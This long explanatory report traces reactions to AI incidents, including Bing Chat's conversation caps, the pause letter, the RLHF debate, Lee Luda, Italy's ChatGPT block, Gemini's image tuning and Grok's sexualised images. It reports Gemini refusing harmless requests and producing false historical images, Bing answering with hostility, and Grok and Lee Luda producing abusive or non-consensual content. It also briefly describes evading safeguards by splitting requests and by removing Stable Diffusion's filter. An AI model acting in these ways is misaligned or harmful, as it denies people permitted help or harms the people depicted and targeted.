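Microsoft had already written on 15 February that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or lead it to answer in a tone its designers had not intended. A language model receives the whole conversation so far each time it replies, so a long quarrel gives it pages of quarrelling to continue. Clearing the conversation removes those pages. Web search could also bring up articles about Bing's misbehaviour, which could then influence its replies.

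On 17 February Microsoft limited each user to five turns per conversation and 50 a day, counting a question and its answer as one turn. It said only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. It also made the chatbot end a conversation when someone asked about its feelings or its code name. Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and by June they were 30 per conversation and 300 a day.

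The first cap made a conversation like Roose's impossible, and reports of new hostile exchanges became less common. But it also angered people who had enjoyed the old Bing Chat, who complained that Microsoft had "lobotomised" it. Some campaigned to free Sydney. By raising the cap in steps, Microsoft could satisfy these users while watching for the old behaviour, much as OpenAI had monitored each stage of GPT-2's release.

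It is less clear that the limit ended the wider criticism, because nobody tracked that criticism week by week and the release of GPT-4 on 14 March gave journalists a new subject. The episode did little commercial damage. Microsoft said on 8 March that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, a figure that covered the whole search engine. The company had withdrawn Tay, an experimental chatbot, within a day, but it repaired Bing Chat while people used it. With Bing Chat, it was trying to take business from Google. Some people who worried about advanced AI later cited Bing Chat as a warning that did not slow developers down.

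### The call for a pause

The next reaction concerned how capable the models were becoming. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and that it was 82% less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks to human survival, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

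More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk, according to Communications of the ACM's *Rage Against the Intelligent Machines*. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it. The signatories asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They did not ask for an end to AI research in general.

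Bengio said that machines could now converse well enough to pass for people, and that even their developers could not be certain that nobody would use them in catastrophic ways. He feared what malicious or careless people might do with GPT-4 and its successors, though he did not expect GPT-4 to act on its own. Stopping a chatbot from insulting people would not address this objection and might strengthen it, because a polite and fluent system is better at impersonating people.

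Other institutions made narrower complaints in the same week. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that criminals could use chatbots to write convincing phishing messages and malicious code. It added that users could trivially bypass ChatGPT's safeguards by splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking steps. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend further deployment of OpenAI's GPT products, arguing that no independent party had assessed GPT-4 before its release. Italy's privacy regulator took action against ChatGPT over personal data.

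Better safeguards could have answered some of these demands. An independent audit before release would have removed one of the advocacy group's main complaints, and protections that criminals could not evade would have met Europol's demands. The open letter asked for more because its signatories doubted that anyone yet knew how to make stronger systems safe. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, thought developers mainly needed ordinary accountability, including proof of proper testing, as in other industries. No major laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter.

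### Did RLHF speed up the race?

After ChatGPT's release, some people who worry about advanced AI concluded that safety researchers had helped start the race they feared. Researchers had developed RLHF for language models partly as a step towards making powerful AI safe, but the method may also have removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots.

Christiano, one of those researchers, answered the charge in January 2023. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, he defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers learn more about the hard problems of controlling AI once they have tried the simple solutions, and that more ambitious safety methods use the same machinery. He also argued that competitors would have adopted RLHF anyway when it became profitable, and that it mattered little to profits at the time because supervised fine-tuning worked nearly as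 well. He warned that leaving models clumsy creates an "overhang", in which people underestimate them and the change is more abrupt when somebody finally makes them useful. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his early work at OpenAI, on RLHF and on training language models, had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

A critic who replied beneath the post thought that RLHF had mattered much more to the business of selling AI, and saw it as almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic argued that earlier companies had struggled most to stop their chatbots from saying controversial things, and that writing enough good examples for supervised training would have been a much more painful way to do that. Competitors had not been rushing to use RLHF either. The critic set aside Anthropic, which had adopted it early, because former OpenAI staff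 had founded the company. Google's sister company DeepMind had also used it, in a research chatbot called Sparrow, but one of Sparrow's leaders had earlier run the language-model work on RLHF at OpenAI, so DeepMind is weak evidence that outsiders would soon have adopted the method independently.

The two then estimated the size of the effect. The critic thought ChatGPT had raised investment in AI by $10 billion, out of a total between $200 billion and $500 billion, or 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept an increase of that size, but he thought it would bring advanced AI forward by no more than a week or two. He put the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic put it at 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the new money would go disproportionately to the most ambitious projects and that Google and Microsoft were now racing. The critic also credited RLHF with at least half of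 ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks. Both sets of figures are guesses, but they show that the dispute was over weeks or months.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) attacked the reasoning behind Christiano's defence. Conjecture is an AI safety company led by Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2. Conjecture argued that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration because somebody else would soon have caused it, the accelerations would add up. It also argued that nobody can use up an overhang without making progress, because finding out what existing models can do is a way of advancing them. Because such advances bring money and prestige, Conjecture wanted safety researchers to have overwhelming evidence before contributing to one.

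Conjecture also argued that a small early gain has large consequences later, because progress is exponential for a time. Suppose that capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 5% today. The gap between the old curve and the new one widens each year, but the new curve reaches every later level only about 26 days sooner. The early gain matters more than this only if it also speeds up later progress, for example by drawing in investors and rivals. Conjecture's argument therefore depends on the same claim that the critic made about ChatGPT.

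Bing Chat briefly looked like a test of whether a company could sell a chatbot without RLHF. According to an unconfirmed theory, Microsoft had relied on supervised training instead. One critic took Bing Chat's behaviour as a sign that supervised training, the next-best method, could not produce a saleable chatbot. Others answered that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly, since earlier models without RLHF had not shown the same faults. Microsoft had not published enough about the training to show which explanation was right, and Bing Chat remained on the market.

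Later evidence supports Christiano on ordinary quality. In May 2023 researchers at Meta and several universities presented LIMA, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples, without RLHF. People judged its replies at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons. The two had different underlying models, so the test does not isolate the effect of the training method. The critic, however, cared about rare bad replies, and LIMA gave unsafe replies to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts. Two systems can seem equally good in ordinary use while one is far more dangerous to its owner's reputation, because even a low rate of bad replies produces many of them when a system has many users. ChatGPT had about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If each had sent one request and one reply in 10,000 had been scandalous, ChatGPT would have given 1,300 scandalous replies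 a day.

The critics would need to show that supervised training could not have kept such replies rare enough for a mass product, and that companies without safety researchers would have taken much longer to find RLHF or a substitute. They would also need to show that the extra money brought dangerous abilities closer rather than only funding more chatbots. Christiano would need to show that a free chatbot with good supervised training would have spread about as fast, even with millions of people trying to make it misbehave. A trial could compare the two methods on the same underlying model, with determined users attacking both. It could not show when competitors would have acted, or whether the safety research that RLHF made possible was worth the lost time.

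## Lee Luda and ChatGPT in Italy, two services withdrawn and brought back

Unlike Bing Chat, Lee Luda and ChatGPT in Italy went out of service and came back in changed form, so we can compare each chatbot before and after. The South Korean company Scatter Lab suspended Lee Luda in January 2021 and relaunched it 21 months later. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to people in Italy at the end of March 2023 and reopened it after about four weeks. In both cases, many of the objections were to the developer's use of personal data, which training a chatbot to respond more politely does not address.

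### Lee Luda's twenty days on Facebook

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and chatted like a friend. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told 채 that 820,000 people had talked to it (*Lee Lu-da 2.0*, 2021).

Luda sounded natural because its replies were messages that real people had written. Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, an app that estimated how much affection two people felt for each other from their messages on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of this app and a similar one. It then built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, from which Luda chose its replies. A chatbot that works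 this way can repeat an insult or a private detail exactly as someone typed it.

Users soon shared screenshots of sexual conversations with Luda and of its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Scatter Lab had expected some trouble and had tested the chatbot on some 2,000 people for about six months. It picked out biased and violent words from their conversations and banned Luda from using them. The chief executive admitted that this was not enough, because some 400 times as many people used Luda after its public release and they found many more ways to provoke it.

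The complaints about data came from a different group, users of the app Science of Love. By 10 January, they were protesting that their private conversations seemed to have leaked, and Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* described a growing online movement to have Luda suspended. Although the app's users had accepted its terms, Scatter Lab had not properly obtained consent from them or from the people they were chatting with.

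How much personal data Luda disclosed is disputed. Kim (2021) reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that it had sent out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab's chief executive replied that the company had stripped such details from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or had parts obscured. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, later found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used for training. His statement and the regulator's finding can both be true if he meant only the database of replies, but the finding weakens his claim that the company had handled the data very strictly.

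On 11 January Scatter Lab apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks and announced the suspension. A Korean AI association called for a relaunch after improvements, according to Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* ("Iruda" is another spelling of the chatbot's name). Users wrote to the company that they had lost a friend, and one said Luda had congratulated them on a birthday when even their parents had not. But on 13 January four civic groups asked the regulator to investigate the company and punish it strictly.

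Two days after that, Scatter Lab promised to destroy Luda's database and model once the official investigations were over. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reported that the company would delete the original chats from its apps only on request. Meanwhile, more than 300 people were joining a lawsuit, and Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reported that they wanted the data preserved as evidence. Destroying the data would reassure some people whose messages Scatter Lab had taken, but it would also make it harder for others to prove their case.

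On 28 April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (then about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law, or about 15 cents for each app user whose messages it had used. The apps' terms included the phrase "new service development", but the commission decided that users could not have guessed from this that their chats would go into a chatbot. It also found that the company had published 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, including 22 first names and 34 locations. The commission's chairman said even the experts had disagreed about the case. All eight violations concerned personal data, so the fine did not address Luda's insults.

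### The second Luda

Scatter Lab relaunched Luda on its own chat platform on 27 October 2022. To address the privacy complaints, it had discarded the old training data, asked Science of Love users for consent again and replaced identifying details in the new data. It had also switched Luda to a generative model, which writes new sentences instead of choosing from messages people had sent. Luda was therefore much less likely to repeat somebody's private words, although generative models can memorise parts of their training text.

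Scatter Lab also had three people check whether training examples were discriminatory, and it added a classifier to flag sexual, aggressive or biased messages from users. When the classifier flags a message, Luda avoids the subject or gives a prepared reply, such as "Isn't that a prejudice?", according to Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI*. The company introduced penalties for abusive users as well.

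Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that Scatter Lab judged 99.56% of a random sample of Luda's replies to be safe, above its target of 99%. At that rate, about one reply in 227 is unsafe. If unsafe replies are spread evenly, a person who receives 300 replies has a 73% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply (1 − 0.9956^300). The sample is also weak evidence of what determined users could get Luda to write. Scatter Lab published no comparable figure for the first version.

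In a three-week trial before the relaunch, people talked to the new Luda about 40% more per week than to the previous model. Asia Economy later reported that the company had two million users and that people spent about 16 minutes a day with Luda. These figures show that plenty of people liked the product, as they had in January 2021, but they don't measure what the people whose messages Scatter Lab had taken thought of it.

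Some complaints continued after the relaunch. Critics had argued that the character itself, an obedient, cute young woman, was sexist. The chief executive rejected this, saying that women in their twenties and thirties had developed Luda. The second version was still a female student. The Seoul Eastern District Court did not rule on the group lawsuit until 12 June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal. Scatter Lab had adopted ethics rules after Luda, but in April 2025 Asia Economy's *High User Immersion on Scatter Lab's AI Platform 'Zeta'* criticised a newer app from the company for provocative and dangerous character chats that might harm teenagers.

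### Italy's order of March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about this in the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

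The leak prompted the investigation, but the order had wider grounds, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out. OpenAI had not properly told people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, that it was collecting their data. It had no legal basis for training on that data, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The service was meant for people over 13, but OpenAI did not check users' ages.

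OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. Reactions to the regulator's order were mostly negative, according to Bollettino ADAPT (2023), and treated the regulator as an obstacle to technological progress. So at least part of the anger in Italy was at the regulator for taking ChatGPT away.

On 3 April OpenAI offered to meet, and two days later it held a video call with the Garante's commissioners. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend its earlier order once OpenAI met the first seven, which were due by 30 April.

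| The Garante's condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | Published a new privacy policy |
| 2. Let non-users object to this use | Put a form on its website |
| 3. Let people correct false data about them, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | Accepted requests by form or email, but was still researching correction |
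| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | Added links on the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop relying on the user contract as the legal basis for training | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| 6. Let users keep their chats out of training | Added an opt-out form |
| 7. Turn away users who state that they are minors | Turned away under-13s and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
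| 8. Plan proper age verification by 31 May | Proposed several methods, then chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante by 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper notices without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the regulators' first seven privacy demands, and ChatGPT returned to Italy that day (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*).

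Eight of the nine conditions dealt with information, data rights, age or publicity. Only the third concerned what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI found it the hardest to meet. A language model has no entry for each person that a company could correct, as it could in a customer database, and the model's false statements come from the same weights as its true ones. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model, so an Italian who asked ChatGPT the same thing in March and in May could expect much the same answer. OpenAI told the Garante that it left websites with large amounts of personal data out of its training material and used software to remove personal details during fine-tuning. These measures may have affected ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI said it had already taken them.

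The age gate was also weaker than the Garante's wording suggested. It let in teenagers who said a parent had agreed, and younger children could get past it by typing an earlier birth year. Yoti's stricter methods let users scan an identity document or take a selfie, from which its software would estimate their age with an average error of 1.79 years.

Complaints about false statements continued elsewhere in Europe. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented, and in April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about its accuracy. The changes in Italy also did not meet the demands of the open letter calling for a pause, which had appeared in the same week as the Garante's order.

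### The fine and the Court of Rome

In May 2023 the Garante objected strongly to OpenAI's information campaign. In June it called the planned newspaper and television items below expectations and refused to let the company use the Garante's logo. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the leak, had not shown that it had identified a legal basis before training began, had not adequately informed people and had launched without age checks. It also counted the missing first campaign against the company.

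The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened its formal case. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that an authority must hand over any case it has not yet decided, and noted that other national authorities had sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

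The court therefore never examined whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stressed this in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. The annulment does not clear OpenAI, but it leaves the Garante's findings without a court's support.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) pointed out the day after the ruling that no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. But it credited the 2023 block with changes including the privacy notice, the opt-out from training and the age check, and argued that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. On that view, the Garante's four-week block achieved more than its next three years of pursuing a fine.

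### Safeguards, time and official approval

ChatGPT's return after four weeks is easier to explain than Luda's. Four weeks gave people little time to lose interest, and OpenAI reopened the service as soon as it had met the conditions. The effects of the safeguards and the regulator's approval can't be separated, because the Garante lifted the ban in exchange for the safeguards. They probably did little to change the minds of ordinary users, many of whom seem to have been annoyed about losing ChatGPT rather than about their data. Reopening it would have satisfied those people even without a new privacy policy. Polls of Italians from March and May 2023 could test this, especially if they separated people who used ChatGPT from people who had only supplied its training data.

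The outcome also depended heavily on which regulator acted. South Korea's commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, in July 2023 over a leak of user data and recommended improvements, according to Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak*. In Italy, a similar failure by the same company had led to a shutdown. Officials also had a large say in when a later service, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, returned after government action in 2026.

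In the 21 months before Luda's relaunch, Scatter Lab replaced the data, the model and the filters, the regulator issued its penalty, and press attention faded. The company also moved Luda from Facebook Messenger to its own platform, where people were less likely to come across it by chance and take screenshots. The filters and the generative model probably reduced the insults, since they acted directly on the cause, but so much else changed that nobody can tell from the relaunch how much they contributed to the calmer reception.

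Scatter Lab suspended Lee Luda on 11 January 2021, as the online campaign wanted, before adding any new safeguards, so those safeguards cannot have been what satisfied the campaign. The civic groups and plaintiffs carried on after the suspension because they wanted punishment and compensation for Scatter Lab's earlier use of the plaintiffs' messages. Better filters could not provide either, and the new consent forms did not make up for that earlier use.

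## Image generators from Stable Diffusion to Gemini and Grok

The people whose private messages went into the chatbot Lee Luda had a grievance against it, though many had never used it. Image generators put far more people in that position, because anyone can ask for a picture of somebody else. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, and makes new ones from written requests. Some can also alter a user's photograph. In 2022, OpenAI's filters on DALL-E 2 drew fairly mild complaints, while users could remove the filter on Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Google's attempt to show varied people in Gemini went wrong in 2024, and in the winter of 2025 to 2026 xAI's Grok publicly generated images of real people undressed because it had so few safeguards against it.

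### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 and gave people access gradually, as it had with GPT-2. It began with a few hundred testers, started inviting a million people from a waiting list on 20 July and opened the service to everyone on 28 September. It had removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and filters checked what users typed and uploaded. Until September it also rejected uploaded photographs of realistic faces.

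OpenAI found that removing pictures with its filter had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions but "man" only 6% less frequent, probably because more of the sexual pictures showed women. The company then gave the remaining pictures different weights in training to restore the balance.

Researchers objected to stereotypes in the images, and some people resented the waiting list and the refusals. OpenAI said in its own risk report that a request for a lawyer mostly produced white men and a request for a nurse mostly produced women. In July the company began to adjust requests that described a person without giving a race or sex, so that "firefighter" would produce a mixture of people. New Scientist reported that the system added words such as "black" or "female" to some requests. Some people were amused by this, but few were angry.

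Stability AI, a London company, published Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August 2022. The download included a filter that blocked images it classified as sexual, but users could remove it. This openness was the main attraction for programmers and artists who had waited months for DALL-E 2.

In September, Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, objected to the release of Stable Diffusion. She wrote to the White House that people had used the model to make pornography, some of it showing real people, and pictures of violently beaten Asian women. She contrasted the release with OpenAI's controlled one and asked officials to consider export controls. Artists complained that Stability AI had trained the model on their work without permission and that users could now request imitations by name. A filter on sexual pictures could not address these complaints. Three artists sued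 in January 2023.

Stability AI then tried a safeguard that was harder to remove. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, it removed sexual images from the training data, which made the model less able to generate them. Some users complained that the company had crippled its product, because the new version also drew bodies badly and was worse at imitating named artists. Two weeks later, the company released version 2.1 with a looser data filter. The original weights were still in circulation, so the stricter training did not protect anyone from people who kept using the first version.

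### Gemini's varied soldiers, February 2024

Google added image generation to its chatbot on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. The company knew that image generators tended to show people in some jobs as white men. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, later explained that Gemini had users all over the world, and that someone who asked for football players or a person walking a dog might want to see a range of people. Google therefore tuned the product to produce that range.

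Google didn't say how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead its AI ethics team, suggested to The Washington Post that the system might add ethnic terms to a request before passing it on, much as DALL-E 2 had done. The tuning produced errors when a request was for historical people whose appearance was already known. Gemini treated race as unspecified in a request for a German soldier of 1943, just as it did in a request for a dog walker, and produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It made the same mistake with popes, Vikings and the founders of the United States.

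Gemini also refused some ordinary requests. Users posted examples in which it declined to show a white couple or family but produced Black ones. Raghavan described this as a separate fault, saying the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Over-refusal is an old complaint about chatbots, and it returned with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

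The examples spread on X around 20 February. Conservative commentators took them as proof that Google was building its politics into its products, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI sold a rival chatbot, called Google's programming racist and "anti-civilizational". Others disliked the pictures because they falsified history or made light of Nazi crimes. On 21 February Google's product lead for Gemini admitted inaccuracies but defended the aim of showing a wide range of people. The next day the company paused the generation of all pictures of people. Raghavan published his explanation on 23 February, and four days later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's answers had been biased and "completely unacceptable".

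The suspension stopped the false pictures at once, but it also blocked every harmless picture of a person. Google did not start restoring the feature until the end of August, first for paying subscribers, and still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or pictures of children. The political complaint lasted longer because it was about whose values Google had been promoting, which an apology and a better image model could not settle. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that restricted which models federal agencies may buy. It cited a major model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders.

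Of the image generators discussed here, Gemini is the clearest case of a safeguard causing a backlash, because people objected to the images the safeguard produced. It is harder to say why DALL-E 2's similar adjustment caused little controversy. It may be because OpenAI was less famous in 2022 and its product had fewer users. By Gemini's release, American politics had also become more preoccupied with diversity programmes, and Gemini's historical mistakes were easy to mock with a single screenshot.

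### Which kinds of control do people support?

A survey from the following weeks helps separate dislike of control in general from dislike of particular kinds of control. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) questioned 1,756 Americans between 1 and 6 March 2024 and 1,800 Germans between 14 and 18 March for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* Both samples came from online panels, with quotas for age and sex, plus political affiliation in the United States and region in Germany. Respondents rated how important four criteria were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

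| Criterion | US average | German average |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Efforts to reduce bias and ensure fairness between groups | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive values and an aspirational view of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

All eight averages are above the midpoint of 4, so there is no sign here that the public wants AI without controls. How people ranked the aims matters more. Americans rated reducing bias only 0.11 points lower than preventing harm, but their support was a full point lower for promoting a better picture of society. Among Germans, support was already half a point lower for reducing bias than for preventing harm.

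Google meant its tuning to be the third kind of control, and for a request for dog walkers it arguably was. For a request for soldiers from 1943, the tuning broke the first criterion, accuracy, which Americans valued most. To critics it looked like the fourth kind, which Americans valued least. The survey therefore fits the view that many people could support Google's aim and still dislike the result.

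The survey can't confirm that view because the researchers did not ask about Gemini or image generators. Respondents also rated each criterion separately, so they did not have to choose between accuracy and fairness. The American interviews took place within two weeks of the suspension, so news about Gemini may have affected the answers.

Two differences between respondents are relevant to Grok. Women rated measures against harmful content about half a point higher than men did, after the researchers allowed for other characteristics. People who strongly supported free speech also rated those measures slightly higher than others did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not think a machine's output deserves the same protection as a person's speech. If so, a filter against sexual pictures of real people would have been among the least controversial controls xAI could have chosen.

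### Grok on X

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which by the time of the scandal also owned the social network X. Google had controlled its pictures of people too tightly, and xAI marketed Grok as free of such control. In August 2025 the company introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content. Grok also had a public account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to show her in a bikini, and the account would post the altered picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

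Journalists had described such cases in May 2025, and by late December they had become a craze. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

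Most of the people in the sexualised pictures were women. Some were actresses, singers or politicians, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and others were ordinary users of X. One woman wrote on 5 January, "I didn't give you my permission." Futurism reported that users also had Grok put women in swastika bikinis, including a Holocaust survivor. Some of the pictures showed children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes one that a user made from a selfie a girl had taken before school.

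AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the people asking for images appeared to be men. It also found that users could get sexualised pictures simply by asking for them. Tay's makers, by contrast, could blame a coordinated attack they had not foreseen.

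Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of monthly users, according to internal documents cited by the law scholar Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Yet xAI had signed the safety chapter of a voluntary EU code of practice, which commits companies to identify risks from sexual images of children and from intimate images made without consent.

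### Counting the images

Nobody outside X could see the full record, so researchers estimated the scale from samples. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X, produced the highest of the three main estimates.

| Who counted | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
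| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. The newspaper counted only women and chose a method that would err on the low side. The campaign group also counted men and children, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. A separate count by the researcher Genevieve Oh gives some support to the newspaper's estimate, which comes to 200,000 images a day. Oh found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, or roughly 160,000 in a day. TechSpot reported that Oh put the sexualised share of Grok's images at 85%, well above the other estimates,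 so the share depends heavily on the definition used.

The number of images of children is less certain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the campaign group found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and used this to estimate 23,338 across X. For a random sample of that size, chance variation would put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could move it further. Vergnolle describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material, but the group's definition of a sexualised image includes swimwear, and the legal definition of abuse material varies by country.

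According to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not look at users' requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people had consented or were real. The count of 3 million therefore includes some pictures that harmed nobody. It also omits harmful pictures that were not classed as sexual. AI Forensics points out that removing a Muslim woman's hijab can humiliate her without making the picture sexual by most definitions.

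Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. The estimates don't directly contradict him, because they cover sexualised images and most of the definitions don't require nudity. But parents can want a sexualised picture of their child removed even if the child isn't naked. Of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January.

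### The limit to paying users

Governments reacted before xAI changed anything. French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, and regulators in Britain and India demanded explanations within days. X said that users were responsible, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This position had some merit, because a small number of people did much of the damage. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse on 7 January, and at least partly located 20 of the worst repeat offenders. But users can be punished only after their images are public, and the company provided both the tool for making the images and the audience for them.

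On 9 January X stopped Grok's account from making images for people who did not pay for a subscription. AI Forensics found that verified users, nearly all of them subscribers, had accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at their early January rate, the total would have fallen by 78%, but the account would still have posted about 44,000 sexualised images of women a day, based on the newspaper's cautious estimate that such images made up 41% of the total.

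The limit also left gaps, since non-subscribers could still alter pictures with another editing button on X and with Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". The office of Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the change was insulting to victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service.

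Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January. The paid limit may not have provoked the blocks, since governments had been alarmed for a week and might have acted anyway, but cutting the number of images by perhaps three-quarters did not calm them.

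The reaction to the limit itself is better evidence that it made some people angrier. Critics who had accused xAI of negligence could now say that the company knew about the abuse and was charging for it. Limiting who can make the pictures also does little for a victim, who is harmed just as much when a subscriber makes one.

### Stronger limits and the end of the blocks

On 14 January X went further and said it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, use Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* reported that X also switched off some functions in places where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikini images.

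In samples by AI Forensics, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around the new year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. The filters probably caused much of the drop, although X must have introduced some of them before it announced them. The limit to paying users had also changed who was making requests, and the craze may have been fading.

The three blocks ended soon afterwards.

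| Country | Block announced | Block lifted | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days |
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days |

Malaysia lifted its block after X said it had added safety measures, and the Philippines lifted its own after xAI promised to remove specific tools. Italy's regulator had similarly let ChatGPT return in exchange for changes. In the Philippines, the promise came only after the block, so the threat of losing a market probably helped prompt it.

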